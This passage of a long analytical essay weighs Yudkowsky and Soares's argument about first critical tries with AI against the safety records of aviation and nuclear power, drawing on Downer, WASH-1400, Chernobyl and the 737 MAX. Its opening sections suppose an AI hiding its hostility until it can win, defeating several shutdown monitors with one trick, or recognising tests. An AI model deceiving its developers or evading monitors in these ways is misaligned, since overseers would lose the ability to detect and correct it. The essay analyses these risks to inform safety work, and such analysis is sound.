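In an earlier exchange with Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with rough numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between systems whose failures people can observe and systems whose failures kill the observers. Researchers notice early versions of twelve changes, find six more by deliberately looking, and are surprised by the other six. If those six cause a third of the researchers' solutions to fail, he expects everyone to die.

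That conclusion depends on how the solutions combine. Suppose six safeguards each have an independent two-thirds chance of holding. The chance of success is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent, if all six must hold, but 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9 per cent, if any one is enough. Another participant in the exchange made the optimistic case with a set of monitors, any one of which could trigger a shutdown. The weak point in that case is the assumption that the monitors fail independently. If one trick by the AI could defeat them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, six monitors might be little better than one.

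Shlegeris objected that the need for safeguards to work in untested conditions proves little unless the argument also shows what about those conditions would make them fail. He thinks the frightening case is an AI already working against its developers, since it can hide its problems until it is able to win. He therefore wants good evidence before then that the AI is not hostile. He also doubted that two dozen things would change between tested and untested conditions, because machine learning does not usually produce that many large jumps. Still, he did not expect the transition to be comfortable or things to break only one at a time.

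Kraus similarly objects that the book never makes clear why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be a point of no return. Without such a break, researchers could use each generation to make the next one safer.

The book's supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, tries to show how well-tested knowledge can fail. Suppose aliens offer people great wealth for delivering a package to another star, and will destroy them if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's mechanics, which makes very accurate predictions in a thousand areas. The only warnings that it breaks down near the speed of light are small anomalies, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who cancelled the mission because of that oddity would be right, but everyone would think the decision absurd.

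The scientists' mistake is easy to avoid if they can speed up in stages. A clock on a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light runs about half a per cent slow, so good instruments would reveal the problem long before it became fatal. But going in stages reduces danger only if a measurable problem appears before the disaster. Steven Byrnes, another researcher commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, gives an example where it doesn't help. If people fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the power and then one with a fifth does not make the full-sized test safe.

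Nobody has shown which of these is the better model of AI. In the comments on the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant argues that such abstract reasoning can't show that the risk of failure is high rather than low. Another replies that testing an AI that can't confidently take over is obviously very different from testing one that can, because only the second has a reason to defect. That commenter admits having little other support for this intuition.

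Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the company Mechanize go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), saying that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. That is a fair complaint about a book that claims near-certainty, but the book's argument is hard to test partly because nobody can safely observe the outcome that would settle it.

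Kokotajlo gives odds, while saying that he has no good quantitative way of estimating them. If people faced a single first critical try with ordinary human optimism as the only other problem, he would give them about a two-thirds chance of success. He expects more than one such try, however, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any generation could go wrong. If each try has an independent one-third chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

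1 − (2/3)ⁿ

which comes to about 56 per cent for two tries and 70 per cent for three. Once he adds secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and the pressure of the race, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies carry on as planned. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower, because governments might agree on good rules first.

### First attempts that worked

People sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time. Carlsmith cites the moon landing, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Atomic Power in Space II* (2026) lists other successful space missions. The Ulysses probe went into orbit over the Sun's poles and operated until 2009, Cassini reached Saturn by way of Venus and Jupiter, and the Curiosity rover landed safely on Mars in 2012. The book also lists an experimental reactor, launched in 1965, that shut down after 43 days because of an electrical fault elsewhere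 in the spacecraft. Yudkowsky chose Mars Observer because it failed, so that example can't show how often careful engineers fail.

Byrnes points out that Germany also had only one attempt at invading France, and its plan worked. One side generally wins a war, so having a single try does not by itself make failure likely. Byrnes still agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment will be very hard, but his reasons are the difficulty of the task itself and the difference between safe tests and the real situation.

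When people succeed on the first real attempt, as in the successful missions, Carlsmith thinks they have usually practised in less dangerous settings that are similar enough to the real one. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that engineers occasionally succeed first time when they have robust tools and theories that predict well, but they think AI lacks both. The two explanations are compatible, since engineers need a good theory to know whether a practice setting is similar enough.

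Small satellites offer some evidence that repeated attempts reduce failures. According to a former aerospace engineer in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, about half of the cubesats (very small satellites that university teams often build) launched up to around 2009 either never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20 per cent, which the commenter attributes mostly to companies launching many copies of one carefully made design and to teams buying parts that had already flown.

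Kokotajlo thinks people could do something similar for AI. They could test systems in very realistic conditions, without the systems realizing they were being tested, so that the real situation would no longer be new. Or they could add enough monitoring and redundancy that one failure would not be a catastrophe. Both would take time, and he doubts that companies will allow it. In several war games run by his group, the AI characters warned company bosses that they could not reliably align the next generation of models and asked to slow down. The bosses overruled them because they feared falling behind.

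## Aviation: whether learning from crashes can make a technology safe

The airline industry has had repeated chances to learn from its failures, and it has used them very well. Yudkowsky thinks the makers of superintelligence will not get those chances. But even in aviation, planes became safe for specific reasons that may not apply to AI.

### The record

Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, measures air safety in deaths per boarding because passengers would want to know their chance of dying if they get on a flight. His worldwide figures, from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, cover both accidents and deliberate attacks.

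| Years | Boardings per death |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

A passenger in the last period was about 39 times safer than one in the first. The risk has fallen by about 7 per cent a year, halving roughly every decade. Barnett sees no sign yet that it is nearing a lower limit.

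The latest figures continue the trend. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Figures for a single year are much harder to interpret. IATA found eight fatal accidents in 2025, while ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counted only scheduled flights and found four, or 0.11 per million departures (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*). Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three. It leaves out the year's worst crash, in which an Air India jet lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad, because officials had not yet categorized the crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, that crash killed 260 people, two thirds of the deaths ICAO counted that year.

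Aviation has reduced both its death rate and its number of deaths, while on American roads the rate fell but the number grew. Boeing's summaries, which cover large jets built outside the former Soviet Union and China, show that deaths on board fell from 6,484 in the decade to 2003 (*Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents*, 2004) to 1,115 in the decade to 2025, or 1,356 with the Air India crash. Airlines operated nearly twice as many flights in 2025 as in 2003.

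This safety came late. Boeing counts 30,434 people killed on board jets since 1959, about 85 per cent of them before 2004. Airlines lost about nine of Boeing's early 707 and 720 jets in accidents for every million flights those models made. For the 737s that Boeing was selling by 2003, the figure up to 2025 is 0.16 per million flights.

### Why testing is not enough

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new airliner before it carries passengers. Every system whose failure could bring the plane down must average more than a billion hours between failures. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers come to know that a machine is reliable, points out in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that a single test system would need over 114,000 years to run that long.

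Even 114,000 years without a failure would be weak evidence. A system with twice the permitted failure rate would still have about a 14 per cent chance of getting through. To see how long a proof would take, suppose engineers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives, for large n,

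p ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 342 years.

The same rule limits what AI developers can learn from testing. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, its developers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than three tasks in 10,000, which could still mean nearly 300 times in a million. This holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they are not if the model can recognise them.

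Engineers struggle to make tests realistic, even though aircraft parts cannot recognise a test. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting birds, they run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and at what speed. Downer calls this the problem of relevance, because a test can differ from real flight in endless ways and nobody has a rigorous method for deciding which differences matter.

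The problem gets worse as the reliability target rises. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, a later essay by Downer, considers a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours. Its designers have to understand anything that might happen to it in that time, such as an odd combination of inputs that crashes the software. To make it ten times more reliable, they have to anticipate events that are ten times rarer, some of which will involve things nobody has thought to test. Small misunderstandings hardly matter for an ordinary machine, but just one can invalidate a claim that a system will fail no more than once in a billion hours.

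### Two parts that fail together

Engineers get around some of these limits with redundancy. An airliner has more engines than it needs to stay in the air, so it can lose one and still land. Redundancy also lets regulators claim more reliability than anyone could test for directly. If each of two parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing during some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

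0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

Engineers can test for one failure in ten thousand, and multiplication turns it into one in a hundred million.

Now suppose that one per cent of each part's failures come from a cause that disables both parts at once. The chance of losing both is then about

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

which is a hundred times higher. Even a tiny share of common-cause failures matters. They stop being the main danger only when they make up less than about one in ten thousand of each part's failures. Testers could hardly measure such a small share, because they would need to see tens of thousands of failures in parts that almost never fail.

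Birds fly in flocks, so a plane that hits one with its left engine is more likely than usual to hit another with its right. An engine can also explode and damage the rest of the plane. Engineers reduce that danger by spacing engines apart on the wings, but they cannot remove it. AI systems that monitor one another could also fail together, since they might share training data or a blind spot.

### Why planes are reliable anyway

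The FAA is rarely wrong about how reliable new planes will be, although this reasoning implies that it often should be. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for most of the day, so after some years anyone can compare their predicted reliability with their actual record. The two match for most modern airliners. Downer cites a 1998 calculation that a traveller would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash.

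Downer explains this paradox by arguing that regulators do not really rely on tests and calculations, although their paperwork implies that they do. An army learns how reliable its rifles are by counting how often they jam, and Downer thinks the FAA does much the same with airliners. It looks at how earlier planes performed, judges that the design changes will do no harm, and assumes the new plane will be about as reliable as the old ones.

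This works only because each new airliner differs so little from its predecessors. Downer says manufacturers have been refining one basic design for almost seventy years. Electronic flight controls and lightweight composite materials promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until air forces had used them for decades. Military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, and they have served as an unofficial test programme for civil aviation.

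Service experience is just as necessary. Faults that escape tests usually appear only in rare circumstances, so finding them takes an enormous number of flights. Someone then has to investigate each failure and change the design, which Downer calls recursive practice, a term he borrows from the historian Edward Constant. The industry has sometimes searched the ocean floor for years to learn why a plane went down. Boeing's designers consult a volume of lessons from past service when they plan a new jet.

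Each of these conditions depends on the others. Without many flights, there are few rare failures to investigate. If nobody investigates them, engineers learn how often planes crash but not how to prevent crashes. If the next design is very different, much of what they learned no longer applies, because the lessons tend to concern specific parts in unusual situations. Predicting reliability is easier than improving it, because regulators need only a similar earlier design and a good count of its failures.

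Comparing successive versions of the Boeing 737 provides a rough check on this account. The table uses Boeing's figures up to 2025 and counts planes that accidents destroyed or damaged too badly to be worth repairing.

| Version | Planes lost | Losses per million flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 737-100 and -200 | 103 | 1.76 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 68 | 0.88 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 23 | 0.16 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

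The improvement across the first three rows did not come from refining one design alone. Boeing attributes 62 per cent of large-jet losses in the decade to 2003 to the flight crew and 14 per cent to the aircraft, counting only losses for which investigators had found a primary cause. Later versions of the 737 also benefited from better pilot training and collision-avoidance systems. Downer acknowledges that unreliable parts now rarely cause airliner crashes. His account explains why the aircraft became so dependable, which is only part of why flying became safe.

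Downer's idea of design stability is also somewhat loosely defined. Other researchers found that many aviation engineers consider the move to composites a radical change. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. He may be right, but if decades of military use are enough to make a new material count as familiar, it is hard to say in advance which changes would count as radical.

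### What investigators found, and what they missed

The Comet, an early British jet airliner, is the standard example of learning from wreckage. Several Comets broke up in flight in the early 1950s. Downer writes that investigators found that the corners of the rectangular windows concentrated stress until the metal cracked, and that airliners now have oval windows for this reason. This popular account is slightly simplified, since the break in the best-known wreck began at an opening for a radio aerial in the cabin roof rather than at a passenger window. The manufacturer had tested the cabin under pressure, but the tests did not reveal the weakness because they did not reproduce some of the conditions that mattered in service.

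Most accidents now provide lessons without killing anyone. Boeing counts 306 accidents to large jets in the decade to 2025, and nobody died in 275 of them. Airlines also study incidents that never became accidents. For his book *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae spent time with investigators at five large airlines and two air safety agencies to see how they do this. Downer, who reviewed the book for LSE Review of Books (2017), thinks hospitals and the operators of nuclear reactors could make more use of near misses too.

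Near misses are valuable because they are common and do little harm, but investigators have to recognise them. When a plane loses one of its two engines and lands safely, the near miss is obvious. But an AI system that considers deceiving its users and decides that the moment is wrong may leave nothing for anyone to report.

Even in aviation, governments do not investigate every accident. A treaty requires them to report on accidents in their territory, but IATA found that they had completed reports as required for only 63 per cent of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure was 81 per cent in Russia and its neighbours and 19 per cent in Africa. African airlines also had the highest accident rate in 2025, about six times the world average. Missing reports can't be the whole reason, since African airlines' aircraft and airports also differ from those elsewhere.

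According to MIT News, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as passengers in the safest group. The risk in the least safe group also halved, but Barnett says these countries could in theory catch up faster by applying what others have already learned. The gap would be much smaller if published lessons were enough, but an airline or a government also needs trained inspectors and the will to act on what the inspectors find.

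### Concorde

Downer argues that designers lose most of what the industry has learned when they depart from the standard airliner. His example is Concorde, which cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as any airliner in service when he wrote. At that speed it needed a new wing shape and alloys that could withstand heat. The wing made it land at a steep angle, so it needed unusual landing gear and a nose that moved out of the pilots' view.

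Only 14 Concordes entered service. In July 2000, one ran over a strip of titanium on a Paris runway, which set off a chain of failures that killed 113 people, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*. It was Concorde's only fatal crash in 27 years, but Downer argues that this was a bad safety record because Concorde made only about 50,000 flights, while the 737 made about 232 million over the same period.

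Both flight counts look wrong. Boeing's 2004 summary lists one Concorde loss and a rate of 11.36 losses per million flights, which implies about 88,000 flights. Its figures for the 737 imply only a little over 100 million flights by the end of 2003. With the corrected count, Concorde's loss rate was still about seven times the average for all the jets in the summary.

One crash is very little evidence about a crash rate. If Concorde had been as safe as the average jet, it would still have had about a 14 per cent chance of losing at least one plane in 88,000 flights. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety and should have refused to approve it, but the crash alone doesn't show that they were wrong. It fits better with his broader argument that nobody could have known how safe Concorde was, even when it retired. The plane was too new for regulators to judge it by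 older ones, and it flew too little to build up a record of its own.

An entirely new kind of AI system would pose the same difficulty when first used. Its developers could test it, but they would have no record of how similar systems had performed in use to make up for the limits of the tests.

### The 737 MAX

Concorde was openly a new kind of plane. The 737 MAX was more misleading, because Boeing presented it as a version of a plane that regulators already knew. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, this gave Boeing access to a more relaxed approval process, based on the assumption that the new 737s were largely the same as the old ones.

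The MAX had larger, more efficient engines than its predecessor. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them farther forward on the wings, which tended to make the nose rise in some stages of flight. Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push it back down. On 29 October 2018, a MAX less than three months old crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another new MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). In both crashes, MCAS was responding to a false reading from a single sensor.

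The MAX shows how a company can exploit design stability. Regulators trust small changes because past experience with the design still applies, so a manufacturer saves time and money if it can make a change look small. Downer writes in his essay on Boeing that no rule can perfectly define a light modification. Somebody has to judge whether a new plane is still essentially the old one, and the company that makes the judgement may have a large financial stake in the answer.

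The crashes also show how long it can take to act on a failure. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) reports that about 400 of the planes were in service when governments grounded them. The grounding came after the second crash, more than four months after the first. The usual process of investigation and repair was under way during those months, but the planes kept flying, and the second crash killed 157 people.

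Accident statistics would not have revealed the problem. Boeing's figures imply that the MAX had made about 7.4 million flights by the end of 2025. If it were as safe as the previous version, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of two or more losses in that many flights. Investigators knew that the MAX had a serious fault because they found out why the planes had crashed. This is a point in favour of aviation's method, and a reason not to judge an AI system's safety by counting incidents without learning what caused them.

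### A door plug and missing bolts

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway broke away from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed out of Portland. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty. Investigators later confirmed early reports that missing bolts were the cause.

Downer found the simplicity of this failure alarming. When a design fault brings down an airliner, engineers usually could not easily have foreseen it. He calls such failures rational accidents because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs. Forgetting to fasten a panel, by contrast, is a mistake that ordinary quality control should catch, long before anyone worries about events that happen once in a billion hours. Downer thinks the MAX crashes also came from avoidable flaws.

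He suspects that Boeing's culture had changed, with managers trained in business gaining influence over engineers. The practices that made planes safe require a company to pay for investigations, admit fault and turn down attractive new designs, often without proof that any single decision prevented a crash. A company that stops doing this saves money immediately, but the damage to safety may take years to appear.

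Downer warns against reading too much into a few incidents, and the accident figures don't yet show a decline in safety. According to Boeing, the rate of fatal accidents in the decade to 2025 was 60 per cent lower than in the decade before, even with both MAX crashes included. But the figures reflect decisions about design and culture made long ago, so if neglect takes years to cause accidents, they would look good for some time after a company had become careless.

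Competition does not easily explain this, since Boeing also had competitors during its best years. Downer (2017, accepted manuscript) cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that aviation has structural incentives to favour safety. Customers notice crashes, and even a reputation for unreliability can ruin an aircraft's sales. Manufacturers in a competitive market therefore put off innovations that would have saved their customers fuel.

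This is the best historical support for Decker's claim that makers will pay for safety because customers demand it. Boeing had that incentive in full when it designed the MAX. More than 4,000 of the planes were in production or on order when the MAX was grounded, so Boeing had a lot to lose. The incentive probably did much to make aviation safe over the decades, but it did not prevent two MAX crashes with the same cause. A manager deciding whether to save a few months sees the benefit immediately, while a crash is only a possibility.

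### What aviation's record would mean for alignment

If AI development met Downer's conditions, developers would have a long record of real use, they would investigate failures thoroughly, and each new system would be similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. There would then be good grounds to expect misbehaviour to become steadily rarer, even without a complete theory of how AI systems work, since aviation's engineers found many faults that no theory had predicted. Regulators could also estimate a new system's reliability from the record of earlier ones, without waiting for a proof that testing could never provide.

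Downer doubts that the method transfers easily even to nuclear reactors, which are far fewer than airliners and much more varied. If it did transfer to AI, its pace would matter, because a failure rate that falls by 7 per cent a year takes about 32 years to reach a tenth of its starting level. AI systems might build up experience faster than planes, because people can use them millions of times a day, but investigators would still need time to understand each failure and developers would need time to change the design.

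Aviation is also an awkward precedent for Decker to cite against a plan to slow AI development, because manufacturers made airliners so reliable partly by holding back new technology for decades. If AI companies followed their example, they would keep using a familiar design after a more capable one was available, and would adopt the new one only after somebody else had tried it for a long time where failures were tolerable.

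They would also have to accept that some lessons come only after people have died. Aviation could accept this because the industry as a whole could recover from each of its crashes.

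## Nuclear power: whether analysis can stand in for experience

Nuclear engineers have tried to avoid relying on accidents to learn what can go wrong. One bad reactor accident can contaminate a whole region, and there are too few reactors for rare faults to show up quickly. Regulators therefore wanted to know how likely a disaster was before one happened. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates that likelihood by combining the failure probabilities of a system's parts. AI developers would need something similar if they had to show that a system was safe before anyone used it.

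### A small event tree

A risk assessment identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident. They draw a branch wherever a safeguard might work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

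Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reactor's cooling pipe leaks once in 100 years and the emergency cooling fails in one leak out of 100. When it fails, the core melts. The containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, then fails to hold in the radioactive material one time in ten.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leak, emergency cooling works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
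| Leak, core melts, containment holds | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Leak, core melts, containment fails | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The core melts about once in 10,000 years, and radioactive material escapes about once in 100,000. A real assessment adds up the frequencies of many such paths.

To find the chance that the emergency cooling fails, analysts use a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the cooling fails if it loses its power supply, which has a chance of 0.0075, or if both its pumps break down, each with a chance of 0.05. The chance of failure is then about

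0.0075 + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.01

As with an airliner's engines, this lets engineers use failure rates they can measure to estimate the chance of something much rarer, but only if the parts fail independently. In Bartel's example, two pumps might fail together because somebody maintained both incorrectly.

The tree also covers only the accidents that someone thought to include. If an earthquake strong enough to break the pipe and both pumps strikes on average once in 2,000 years, it adds 0.0005 to the yearly chance of a meltdown, five times as much as everything in the tree combined.

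### From WASH-740 to WASH-1400

The first big American study of reactor accidents, WASH-740, hardly dealt with probability. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published it in 1957. It estimated that if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). After polling experts, the AEC put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some experts refused to give a number, Bartel writes, because doing so would suggest that the chance could be quantified.

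An update in 1965 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown. The AEC hoped to show that such an accident was very unlikely. One estimate, based on very little operating data, showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another, which relied partly on judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. The AEC's staff considered these estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

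Until 1966, engineers counted on the containment to hold no matter what happened inside it. That year, reviewers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might melt through its vessel and then breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and would have to argue that one was very improbable.

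Using analysis in place of experience meant relying heavily on numbers that nobody could check. General Electric, which built reactors, said the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance was less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The shutdown relays at a West German reactor had already been disabled by a defect they shared, so common-cause failure was a real danger.

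In 1972, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger study, WASH-1400. Many of the AEC's leaders hoped it would discredit WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, said he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life. Rasmussen won them over in May 1973 with a rough estimate of one in a million, before he had done much of the fault-tree work. After that work, the estimate in the 1974 draft was one in 17,000, almost sixty times higher. The main dangers were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, but regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks.

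This is good evidence for the method, because the analysis contradicted the people who commissioned it. The final version, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), presented its results less carefully. Its summary compared the risk from reactors with the risk from plane crashes, as if people knew both equally well. Downer argues that the study also ended official scrutiny of what a major accident would do, by treating such accidents as too unlikely to matter.

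A committee led by the physicist Hal Lewis reviewed the study in 1978. It praised the fault trees but found that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, looked at only two reactors and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small leak and a series of human errors.

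### Prediction and record

The actual accident rate is much higher than one in a million, but estimates vary, partly because accidents are counted differently. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or between one in 2,000 and one in 5,000. The count is three if Fukushima is treated as one accident and five if its three melted reactors are counted separately. Downer cites an estimate of one in 3,000 and another of one in 1,300 to 3,600. The highest of these rates would mean about eleven meltdowns by 2011, so it probably includes partial meltdowns at small early reactors.

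The world's reactors have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years in total, with no meltdown since Fukushima. That brings the simple count down to between one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years and one per 7,000. The risk may have fallen, but the figure would have improved with each year without an accident even if the risk had stayed the same.

Other researchers count expensive accidents instead of meltdowns. The 2012 study used a database of 99 incidents that researchers had compiled from archives and news reports, with a damage estimate for each. It concluded that industry analysis underestimates the frequency of events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) says that almost all studies comparing risk assessments with the record find the assessments far too optimistic. Its researchers also had to build their own database, because the International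 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes no historical list of accident severity ratings.

These comparisons can rule out extreme claims. If the chance of a meltdown were one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of seeing even one in 15,000 reactor-years would be only about 1.5 per cent. More modest claims are much harder to test. If the chance were one in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be about 19 per cent. The record therefore can't rule out that reactors meet a target of one in 10,000, but it doesn't show that they do.

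Confirming the target under the 3/n rule that limits aircraft testing would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 75 years for 400 reactors. Those reactors would also have to be similar enough for their records to be combined. Downer points out that they differ in type and generation, and that builders adapt each one to its site. Nuclear power has little of the long experience or design stability that aviation can rely on.

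After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many experts said that those accidents had little bearing on reactors of other designs. That was reasonable, but Downer notes that, by the same reasoning, decades without a meltdown at some plants are weak evidence that a plant of a different design is safe.

### What people knew before each accident

The accident at Three Mile Island began when the pumps that carried heat away from the reactor stopped, according to a summary of Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Backup pumps started, but workers had closed the valves in front of them two days earlier, and a repair tag hid a warning light. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and failed to close. Its indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. This all happened within thirteen seconds of the pumps stopping. Later, while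 a third of the coolant escaped, the operators cut back the emergency water because the system appeared too full on their instruments.

WASH-1400 had drawn attention to small leaks and human error. A more specific warning came eighteen months before the accident, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and someone noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the mistake could be far worse at high power, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island.

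Chernobyl's reactor had two dangerous features. If its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up, which would produce more steam. Its shutdown system could also briefly speed up the reaction. Operators stopped the reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep it going, but most rods had graphite sections underneath. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there sped up.

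On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. They had raised almost all the control rods out of the core, and the reactor was at less than a third of the planned power. When they pressed the shutdown button, which lowered the rods back in, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) says that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that lowering the rods was probably a decisive factor.

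A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA report reprints, says that engineers had predicted the effect of the rods. They confirmed it by experiment in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. They had identified a dangerous flaw but had not worked out the whole accident. The scientists responsible thought that more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The report supports only part of a popular account, which holds that Soviet engineers had calculated this failure in advance and officials had judged the fix too costly.

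The report says there was apparently a widespread view that the necessary conditions would never arise. It gives no sign that cost blocked the repair, and one proposed measure, a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise, needed no new equipment.

Money and production did affect other decisions. The Soviet commission found that designers had judged the shutdown system by how well it kept electricity flowing, though its purpose was to keep the reactor safe. Muellner writes that a feasibility study had ranked the design third for the Chernobyl site, but officials chose it because parts were available. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported in 1986 that Soviet engineers switched to richer fuel after the accident, which made such plants less economical to run. That added expense doesn't show that anyone had rejected the earlier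 repair to save money.

A reactor of the same type in Leningrad had also had an accident in 1975. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. Experts who examined the design asked for a faster shutdown system, but nobody built one until after 1986. The new system could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds, compared with 18 for the old one.

Chernobyl's operators never learned the real cause of the Leningrad accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the 1986 test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the operators' documents did not mention that the shutdown system could raise the reactor's power. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the IAEA agrees that the operators did not understand the danger. It still considers some of their decisions very poor, especially changing the test on the spot.

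In 1986 the IAEA largely accepted the first Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident, which blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the control rods. Nikolai Steinberg, who led the later Soviet commission, describes in Nuclear Engineering International how an inspector traced the accident to the designers' violations of safety rules. The IAEA revised its own account in 1992. Investigators draw the wrong lesson if the people responsible for a design control what they learn about it.

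At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. According to Downer, the plant's safety analysis had misjudged both the tsunami risk and the independence of the generators. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant was prepared for only about 6. Managers asked for more study and had built no new defences by the time the tsunami arrived, at a height of around 15 metres.

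One generator survived because it was air-cooled and stood in a separate building, and it kept two other reactors at the plant from melting down. In the 1960s, an AEC adviser had argued for independent safeguards of different kinds, when General Electric wanted to rely on many copies of the same kind of equipment. WASH-1400 had also identified the loss of all power as an important danger, but American regulators did not issue a rule about it until 1988.

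Somebody had identified much of the danger before each of the three accidents. In hindsight, the warnings may look clearer than they were, because engineers also warn about many accidents that never happen. But the engineers at Chernobyl had measured the flaw on the actual reactor, and it is hard to see what more they could have done to establish that it existed.

### Why the record may still be a success

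Even with these accidents, nuclear power has killed very few people for the electricity it produces. Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 3 for gas and 25 for coal. Most deaths from coal come from air pollution. Researchers disagree about how many people will eventually die because of Chernobyl, but even if the nuclear figure were a hundred times higher, it would only about equal the figure for gas.

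Containment also helped. An extra barrier like this can be valuable even when analysts have misjudged the chance of needing it. About 33 hours into the accident at Three Mile Island, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building, producing half the pressure the building could withstand. The public received no significant dose of radiation. Chernobyl had no full containment, although the Soviet commission thought there was too little research to say whether it would have made much difference.

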